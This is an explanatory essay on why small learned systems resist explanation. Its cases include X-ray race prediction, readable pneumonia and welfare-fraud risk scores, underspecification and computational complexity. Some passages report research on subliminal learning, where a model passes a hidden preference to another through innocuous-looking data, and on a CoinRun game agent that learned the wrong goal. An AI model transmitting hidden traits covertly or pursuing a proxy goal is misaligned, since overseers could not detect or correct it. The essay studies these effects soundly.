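Suppose a classifier combined 50 independent clues, each with an AUC of only 0.61, which is the AUC of breast density and age together. If each clue followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the classifier would have an AUC of 0.976. Removing any one clue would lower it only to 0.975. Researchers who tested the clues one at a time would find that each was too weak to explain the result and that the network performed almost as well without it. Every clue might still have a simple name, such as the angle of the shoulders or the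 width of the black border.

Gichoya and colleagues combined several known traits and reached only 0.65, which counts against those traits as the explanation. But they took most of the traits from medical records, which don't list everything visible in an X-ray. Their tests rule out an explanation that depends on one place in the image, one level of detail or one familiar trait, but not one that depends on a long list of describable differences.

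The mislabelled photographs show that the other possibility is realistic. The second network learned real facts about cats and ships from changes that look like noise to people. A computer can measure those patterns, but nobody has a word for them. The race signal could likewise consist of thousands of slight differences in brightness and texture that are meaningful only when added together. In that case, even an exact formula for the signal might not help a doctor see it.

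To show that they had found the signal, researchers could measure a proposed feature without using the network, predict race from it about as well as the network does, and then alter it in the images to see whether the network's predictions change. Showing that no useful description exists is much harder. A failed search is only weak evidence, because people may not have thought to look in the right place. The reversed colours at Mount Sinai, for example, were easy to describe once somebody had looked at the images.

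## Readable risk scores in a pneumonia study and a welfare office

An X-ray classifier takes pixels as inputs, and a single pixel means little on its own. Hospitals and welfare offices also use learned systems whose inputs have names, such as age, temperature or savings. Designers of these systems can choose a readable model, which lets a person see how each input changes the output. If opacity comes from not knowing the mechanism, a readable model should remove it. Researchers tried one family of readable models on pneumonia patients, and the city of Amsterdam later used the same family to screen welfare applications. Both systems are simple in that each has one narrow task.

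### A score made of curves

The models in this family are generalised additive models with a few pairwise terms. They calculate a score by addition:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Each f with one input is a curve that anyone can plot on a chart. Each f with two inputs is a grid of colours, for cases where the effect of one input depends on another. The score is the logarithm of the odds, and a standard formula turns it into a probability:

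probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of −2.2 means about 10%.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. They had records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model has 46 inputs and 10 pairwise terms. Its age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point.

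The calculation for a feverish 86-year-old with asthma might look like this. The asthma figure is invented, and so is the assumption that everything else adds up to zero:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Everything else | 0 |
| Total | −1.15 |

A score of −1.15 means a 24% risk of death. Without asthma, the score would be −0.85, a 30% risk. Anyone can see from the table which input changed the score and by how much.

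The model was also accurate, with an AUC (the measure used for the X-ray classifiers) of 0.858 on patients outside its training data. Two less readable methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.849 and 0.846. Logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight, scored 0.843.

### Why asthma looked protective

The real model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, the opposite of what doctors would expect. The pattern had first turned up in the mid-1990s, when a large project tested several kinds of model on pneumonia data. One method produced written rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

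Caruana and colleagues explain that the rule described the records correctly. Asthma patients who caught pneumonia usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. The records therefore show how often asthma patients die with that treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to send one home needs to know how often they would die without it. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthma patients home without the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

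The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the project team decided the networks were too risky to use on patients. Although the team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs and training again, they worried about similar patterns that they had no way of finding. If pregnant women also received prompt treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned the asthma effect, they could see the weight and change it.

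Nobody seems to have checked what the neural networks had learned about asthma. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks must have learned the same thing as the rules, which is plausible because the pattern was in the data and the networks fitted the data better. Similarly, *GAM Changer* (2021) found an odd pattern with age in the readable model's predictions for the same 14,199 patients. The pattern also appeared in two tree-based models of about equal accuracy, where it was harder to detect.

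The readable model justified the 1990s team's caution. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients get care sooner. The curve for heart rate revealed a quirk in the records. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none, apparently because hospital staff entered zero whenever the rate was normal.

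### The repair and its limits

An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting one term doesn't affect the others, because each curve averages zero over the training patients. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes software for making such edits by hand. Its example edits delete the asthma effect and smooth out a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87. It calls the deletion conservative because asthma arguably should raise the risk.

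A test on past patients can't show whether the repair worked. The asthma patients in the test records also received intensive care, so the repaired model will probably look slightly less accurate than the original. A proper check would mean withholding treatment from some patients at random, which would be unethical. The case for the repair rests on what doctors already knew about asthma. They noticed the curve because it contradicted that knowledge, and they might have accepted a misleading curve that looked sensible. Caruana and colleagues could only guess where medical knowledge gave no clear answer. They thought a small jump in risk at 67 might be related to retirement and health insurance. The jump at 86 could mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or be an accident of training.

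Readable curves are also less informative when inputs overlap, as distance and stops did in the courier's records. Suppose that every pneumonia patient with asthma wheezes and no other patient does. Training could then produce any of these three models:

| | Asthma | Wheezing | Total | Total after deleting asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Model 2 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
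| Model 3 | +0.20 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.50 |

All three models give the same score for any given patient, but deleting the asthma term fixes only Model 1. In Model 3, asthma appears to be dangerous, as doctors expect, so they might leave the term alone, and deleting it would make the error worse.

Real inputs overlap only partly, so the records narrow the choice of curves. But the pneumonia data include correlated inputs, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, and Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated input and retraining the model would change the curves. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) predicts that adding one input highly correlated with asthma would probably reverse the asthma effect. The asthma curve therefore shows accurately how the model uses asthma to predict risk, but not how asthma affects patients.

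Caruana and colleagues trained a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as the best alternative, but it has more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to a patient's risk, since usually fewer than 100 matter for any one person. This makes a single prediction easy to check, but experts found the asthma problem by carefully examining the whole pneumonia model, and the second model is too large for that.

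### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers already reviewed every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people and be right more often. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

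Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a version of the additive model used in the pneumonia study. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an investigator would check each flagged application before a full investigation, and another employee would make the final decision.

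The city also asked for outside opinions. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents people on benefits, objected. The city then reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. The council still wanted the experiment stopped, writing in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

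The city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
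| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants, whose flags were more often mistakes. The city decided to judge fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, against Dutch applicants and women.

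Since nationality was not an input, the bias must have come from inputs that differ between the groups, or from how those inputs combine. The city changed how much each past case counted in training, because it could not fix the bias by deleting one curve, as doctors could with asthma. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. For Western applicants it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

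Reweighting did not make the model fairer by every measure. The original model was already more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap, shown in the last row of the table, grew after reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that this would be hard to detect.

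### The bias changes direction

In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct. It also had a new bias. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. That November the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and went back to relying on caseworkers.

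Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The model's scores were therefore too high for ordinary applicants, and the city could have corrected for this by raising the threshold above 0.56.

Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected, but the earlier test on recent applications showed no sign of that. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants, which would be a distribution shift. The labels could also have contributed, since the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective.

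Chance could also explain the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. That would be 80 men and 98 women. If the model had no bias, a gap of at least that size would appear about one time in six. The actual rates may have been higher, which would make chance less likely. The sources also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so it's unclear how directly the city could compare the model with the caseworkers.

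Privacy law prevented Lighthouse Reports from examining individual applications, so it designed tests that the city ran. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The model's readable form helped little with any of this. A curve can show that having several addresses raises the score, but not how many addresses women have compared with men, or how many of the people flagged made no mistake. To predict how a score will affect different groups, researchers need to know about the applicants as well as the model.

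The Dutch student finance agency used an even simpler score to decide which students to check for wrongly awarded grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as "simple rule-based". It scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023 and contributed to indirect discrimination. The original auditors could not measure the bias from the rules alone, so they needed figures on students' origins from the national statistics office.

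### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam's welfare score was much harder to read. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that it combined 315 inputs through hundreds of decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. The training program also builds Smart Check's curves out of small trees, but each of those trees uses only one input, or two for a pairwise term, so the trees that use only assets add up to one curve. When trees combine many inputs, the effect of one answer can depend on many others, and no single curve describes it.

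The inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' opinions. A *WIRED* story reprinted by 1619 Education quotes a note in one woman's file that described her clothing, make-up or hairstyle as "unsuitable for job application". Race and place of birth were not inputs, but language skill can stand in for ethnicity.

The journalists obtained the model, its code and its training data, so they could experiment on the score directly. They found it was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, among others. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam's model was far easier to read, but in both cities people discovered the bias by testing the model. The most important difference may be that Amsterdam ran its tests before and during the pilot, while Rotterdam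 had used its score for years before outsiders tested it.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Readable models are only useful if the people who see them can spot errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that had either two inputs or eight. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its answer. The two models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

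The clear two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount, so people who saw it were, unsurprisingly, the best at predicting its estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. Most people in both groups would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

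The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to overprice. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the model's estimate. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

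Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. To test this, they showed some participants in the fourth experiment a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again did worse without the message, but did about as well as the others when they saw it. This supports the researchers' explanation, although the message also helped people who saw a black box.

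The participants were members of the public doing a single task, and doctors or benefits investigators might behave differently. The experiments also give a reason to favour readable models, because the researchers knew which apartments would fool the model from reading its formula and seeing how heavily it weighted bathrooms. A readable model may help someone looking for faults even if it does not help someone who has to make a quick decision.

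### Rudin's case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known argument for requiring readable models. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the common belief that more accurate models are necessarily harder to read. When inputs have clear meanings, as in medical records or criminal histories, Rudin says simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of the methods differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results mattered more, because it led the team to correct errors in the data.

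Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, a learned model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicted an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

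Staff are also more likely to make mistakes on long forms. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. However, COMPAS is unexplained mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it without standard machine learning, and that it would probably be readable if the company published it.

Rudin also objects to the usual alternative, keeping the black box and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody can tell which. Even a second model that always agrees may reach its predictions in a different way. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age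 and criminal history.

Rudin argues that accurate readable models should be common because limited data usually allow many different models to perform almost equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. This seems right for tasks like pneumonia risk, but models that fit equally well may have different curves, like the three versions of the asthma score. An expert who picks the one that looks most sensible may be choosing a model whose errors are hard to see. Rudin accepts that small changes in the data can lead to a very different model, but regards having a choice of models as an advantage for experts.

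Images are a harder case, because individual pixels have no meaning on their own. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with stored parts of training pictures, such as a typical head or throat. These were roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But on an X-ray, a matching patch, like a heat map, would show where the signal is without showing what it is.

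Readable models failed in Smart Check and the apartment experiments, but neither case shows that a black box would have been safer. Rotterdam's score was also biased, and people with the black-box apartment model lost their advantage once a message pointed out the unusual apartments. These failures are evidence against treating readability as a substitute for testing, but Rudin does not propose that.

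Rudin suggests two possible rules that go further than existing rights to an explanation. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that applying the stronger rule too broadly could discourage companies from taking part. Smart Check would have satisfied the stronger rule because it was a readable model, but finding its new bias would still have required the pilot.

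## Why small systems can be hard to explain

People could read Smart Check's curves but could not predict whom it would wrongly flag. Anyone can look up the next price in the pricing tables, but economists disagree about what keeps prices high. The table compares the seven cases on the four questions about a learned system: whether people can see every part, predict its behaviour in new conditions, describe its mechanism, and explain why training produced it instead of another system with an equal score.

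| Case | Parts visible | Behaviour predictable | Mechanism known | Origin in training known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved circuit | No, the 1,800 bits leave out the silicon | Partly | Partly, but not what stores the pulse length | Partly |
| Pricing tables | Yes | Yes, once learning stops | Disputed | Partly, with poor exploration the likeliest cause |
| Clock arithmetic and card shuffling | Yes | Yes, researchers can check every input | Mostly for clock arithmetic, and for about half the card-shuffling networks | Partly |
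| 432-parameter network | Yes | Only by running it | For about 5 of its 16 units | No |
| Game agents | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly, for the wrong goals |
| Image classifiers | Yes | Partly | Rarely, and not for race in X-rays | For some shortcuts |
| Readable risk scores | Yes | Not their effect on groups of people | Yes | For the asthma effect, but not for Smart Check's new bias |

Most rows cover several systems, so the entries are rough. Only the evolved circuit had hidden parts, so they account for little of the difficulty. Knowing a system's mechanism is largely separate from being able to predict its behaviour. Researchers can explain that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin because both goals earned the same reward in training, but nobody has fully worked out how its network picks a move.

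### Training that scores only behaviour

Engineers usually give each part of a circuit a job and avoid arrangements that are hard to reason about, because somebody will have to check and repair the result. A training program keeps whatever scores well, even if it is hard to reason about. But the lack of pressure towards readability doesn't explain why learned systems should turn out unreadable. Training also scored the card-shuffling networks only on their answers, yet 20 of them settled on the same 16 dimensions, one of two sets that researchers could have calculated in advance.

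Training can also use anything that affects the score, including details that the designers' description leaves out. The logic diagram of Thompson's circuit, for example, left out whatever stored the pulse length. Doctors think of a chest X-ray as a picture of a chest, and that description leaves out the make of the machine and how the hospital stores black and white. No general theory predicts which omitted details a system will use, so researchers have mostly had to find them one at a time.

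### Many models with the same score

If several models score equally well, the score can't determine which one training produces. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when people use such models. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on test data like the training data.

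Their simplest example has only two parameters. A standard model of an epidemic uses the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

The early figures therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 5% with the second. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D from which training started.

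They found the same problem in larger models:

- They built 1,000 linear formulas that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each formula used a different choice from the same clusters. All the formulas did about equally well on British people, but their accuracy on other people varied much more, and the British results hardly predicted it (a correlation of 0.135).
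- They trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in their random numbers. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.
- They trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but not for the new one.

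D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the unwanted behaviour improves the score. Any model that fitted the pneumonia records well would probably learn that asthma lowers the risk, so retraining with new random numbers would not help. The hospital shortcut in the X-ray networks is similar. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that looked for the coin could have scored as well as one that ran to the right.

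Ties of this kind make explanation harder. Training may have produced one model rather than another only because of a random starting value, which explains little even if somebody recorded it. An explanation of one model may also fail for another with the same score, as happened with the card-shuffling networks. The variation has limits, though, since researchers found the same main structures in five Sokoban networks. D'Amour and colleagues measured differences in behaviour, so their results don't show how often two models with the same score have different mechanisms.

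### Parts that share work

Researchers often test what a part does by removing it, which can mislead them if other parts do the same job. Suppose two units carry the same signal and a third switches on if either is active. Removing one of the two changes nothing, so it looks idle, but removing both stops the third from switching on. To rule this out in a network of 512 units, researchers would have to test 130,816 pairs, and then larger groups. Thompson met the same problem with cells that seemed unimportant when he clamped them one at a time but mattered together.

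*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares such experiments with work on brains. When researchers temporarily silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing soon recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, so its effect doesn't show what the silenced region does by itself. In language models, later parts can partly make up for a removed part, and how much they do so varies with the input.

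Even a clear effect can fit several accounts of what a part does. Experiments that altered the network supported both explanations of card shuffling, but both were incomplete. Hu and colleagues also point out that researchers can split a network's internal activity into meaningful features in more than one way, so finding a tidy set of features is not enough to show that the network computes with them. They recommend stating what operation a part performs and predicting which later quantities should change when someone alters that part and which should not.

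### Learning from another learner

Some systems are hard to explain because they learned from each other, as the pricing programs did. A general theory of such pairs would have to account for how both systems learned together over time, and so far proofs exist only for simplified games.

One learner can also pick up a skill from another without anyone intending it. Cloud and co-authors reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They tuned a language model to prefer owls and had it write strings of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. The effect also appears in small networks that read handwritten digits, where it is easier to study. The experiment has four steps:

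1. Give two networks, the teacher and the student, the same random starting parameters. Each has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing.
2. Train the teacher to read digits, scoring only its ten digit outputs.
3. Feed random noise to both networks and train the student to copy the teacher's three extra outputs.
4. Test the student on real digits, using the ten outputs that nobody trained.

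The student has never seen a digit or a label, so it should get only about 10% right by guessing. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 runs of the experiment with networks of about 270,000 parameters. The students averaged 55%, with individual results from 26% to 76%.

Cloud and co-authors proved that this should happen if the networks share a starting point and each takes one small training step. The argument is short. Let d be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let s list how sensitive one extra output is to each parameter for a given noise image. The teacher's extra output has then moved by s·d, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. To close that gap, gradient descent changes the student's parameters by

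r × (s·d) × s

where r is the size of the training step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's change is

r × (s·d)²

and a square can't be negative.

Suppose the networks have two parameters, with d = (0.2, −0.1), s = (3, 1) and r = 0.1. The teacher's output has moved by 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the student's parameters change by (0.15, 0.05). The student's second parameter moves opposite to the teacher's, but the overlap is still positive, at 0.15 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.025. The teacher moved in the direction that lowered its digit errors fastest, so a small step by the student with a positive overlap lowers the student's digit errors too.

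If the two networks start from different random values, their extra outputs differ for reasons unrelated to digits, and the same parameter has different effects in each. The overlap is then no longer a square and can just as easily be negative as positive. In experiments in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), students with the teacher's starting values got 75% right, compared with 9.5% for students with different ones.

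The proof covers a single step, but real training takes hundreds or thousands. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's steps and the steps that would have improved its digit reading were almost at right angles, with a slight overlap on 78% of steps. They showed that these small overlaps cause the student to learn digits by removing the overlapping part from each step. The student still copied the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

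The networks also have to stay fairly close to their shared starting point. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) trained some teachers with larger steps, which moved their parameters further from that point. One group of teachers still read 95% of digits correctly, but their students did no better than guessing. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that students improve as the teacher learns more, then get worse once it has moved too far.

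The student's training data consisted of noise and three meaningless numbers, and its training score did not involve digits. Explaining why it can read digits also requires knowing that it once had the same parameters as a network that learned to read them. An explanation for one kind of system may also not apply to another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to a fixed shift in their internal activity, but in the equivalent test on digit networks, where only the constants added inside the network could change, students scored close to chance.

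### Questions that are hard to compute

Some questions about a model are hard even for a computer that can read every parameter. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees, linear models and ReLU networks that answer yes or no to a list of yes-or-no inputs. They call a kind of model more interpretable if a computer can answer questions about its decisions more efficiently:

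| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Would these inputs alone guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that would guarantee it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

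"Easy" means some method always finishes in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no such method exists.

The fewest input changes that would reverse a linear model's decision are easy to find because the inputs have a fixed order of importance. Suppose a model adds 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1 points for five answers and approves anyone with at least 8. An applicant with all 13 points still has 8 after losing the most valuable answer, but only 4 after losing the top two. Reversing the approval therefore takes two changes, and there is no need to try other combinations. In a ReLU network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so there may be no fixed order to use.

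ReLU networks can also carry out logic. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and ReLU(1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. With enough of these units, a network can represent any logic puzzle, such as a school timetable with hundreds of conditions. Finding out whether any input makes that network output 1 is as hard as finding out whether any timetable meets all the conditions. Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to verify a network, for example by proving that no small change to an X-ray could reverse a diagnosis.

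Finding a circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that can do a job by themselves, is like the third question, but with units instead of inputs. A computer can try all 65,536 subsets of 16 units, but 512 units have too many subsets to try, a number with 155 digits. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this kind of analysis from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

These theorems rule out a method that answers such questions quickly and exactly for every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Hardness describes how the work grows across a whole family of models. For a network with ten yes-or-no inputs, a computer can list all 1,024 cases. Even a large trained network may have a regular structure that makes this kind of search unnecessary, as the circles in clock arithmetic did. Nobody has shown that training tends to produce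 networks that resemble difficult timetables. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work.

An easy computation does not guarantee understanding either. Once a rival's pricing table is fixed, a computer can find the most profitable plan against it exactly, yet researchers still disagree about the mechanism. A decision tree with a million branches is easy by this standard, but no one could understand it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and the ranking depends on the question. Trees rank above linear models on the last question in the table and below them on the third.

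### Wolfram's minimal models

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that learned systems typically have no mechanism that anyone could summarise. In his view, training samples the huge variety of things simple programs do and keeps something that "happens to work". He bases this on computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run every step.

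Wolfram's main evidence comes from grids of black and white cells. Each cell gets its colour by applying one of two simple rules to its neighbours in the row above. Training flips the rule in one random cell at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the score worse. Wolfram used this method to find grids whose pattern dies out after exactly 30 or 50 rows, and others that calculate a simple function or carry out logical operations. Most of them look random, and he could not identify a mechanism in them.

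He also built some solutions by hand. One of his examples is a function of three yes-or-no inputs, which can be written as

p XOR q XOR r XOR (q AND r)

where XOR is true if exactly one of two things is true. A grid that follows this formula piece by piece is readable, but it is considerably larger than the ones training found. Wolfram concludes that forcing learned systems to be understandable would probably cost them much of their power.

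The grids show that even very simple training can produce solutions that look like a mess, but a shorter description of those solutions may still exist. Wolfram judged them mainly by looking at pictures, and someone looking at a picture of a clock-arithmetic network's parameters would not have seen the circles without knowing to look for frequencies. His maps also show regions where changing any one cell has no effect. Thompson cut his circuit from 100 cells to 32 by finding such cells, and the trained grids may likewise have a simpler core.

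The training method also matters. For the task of surviving a set number of rows, Wolfram started from a grid with the same rule everywhere and tried always making the single best change. This produced what he calls a very "mechanical" solution. Some of the messiness may therefore come from random changes that stayed because they did no harm, rather than from the task.

Several of the seven cases count against the general claim. Researchers found short descriptions for the 10-parameter network, for clock arithmetic apart from one disputed step, and for about half of the card-shuffling networks. They could also partly read the Sokoban network's plans. But researchers chose several of these tasks because they had neat mathematical solutions, which made short descriptions easier to find. The 432-parameter network and the race signal in X-rays are better examples of what Wolfram describes, at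 least for now.

Wolfram allows for exceptions, which he calls pockets of reducibility, and says that every irreducible system contains some. This makes the claim hard to test, because any explanation researchers find could count as a pocket. The claim would be easier to test if it included a prediction of which systems have a useful pocket.

### Whether the systems are merely understudied

These systems may seem mysterious only because few people have studied them for long. Several cases support this. The reversed colours in some of Mount Sinai's X-rays were easy to see once somebody looked. Each new study of card shuffling improved on the one before. Subliminal learning in small networks looked bizarre in 2025, but within about a year several teams had measured what causes it. The 432-parameter network has been public only since January 2026, and few people seem to have published attempts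 to explain it.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give reasons to expect more progress. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers know the equations and can record every parameter at every step. What makes networks hard to understand, they argue, is how the data, the network and the training procedure interact. They see a theory forming from five kinds of result:

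- simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly
- limits, such as infinitely wide networks, where the mathematics becomes simpler
- simple laws for overall quantities, such as how accuracy improves with size
- methods for separating the effects of settings such as the size of the training step
- patterns that recur across many networks and tasks

Learning mechanics is a proposed theory that its proponents compare to physics. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and the theory would similarly predict mostly averages and overall trends.

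This may not help much with the systems in the table. An average over many networks would not show what the undeciphered units of a particular network do, or which of several equally good models a given training run will produce. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to break down "in many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". They leave the details of individual networks mainly to interpretability research, which they compare to biology. Their argument is good evidence that people will understand training better, but weaker evidence that people will be able to explain any given small network.

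Lack of attention explains some cases better than others. Economists have studied almost the same pricing programs since 2020, with complete access, and still disagree. Many teams have looked for the race signal in X-rays since 2021. But neither the seven cases nor the complexity theorems prove that an explanation doesn't exist. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that explaining a small system can take specialists years, far longer than training it.

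### Whether smaller means easier

Within one family of systems, smaller ones are usually easier to explain. ARC fully explained its network with 10 parameters, more or less explained the one with 32, and got stuck on the one with 432. Barceló and colleagues also proved that, if the parameters have few enough digits, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Their proof relies on a further assumption from complexity theory.

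A smaller network is not always easier to explain than a larger one from a different family. The clock-arithmetic networks have over 200,000 parameters, but researchers understand them much better than the network with 432. ARC's results on large random networks also suggest this.

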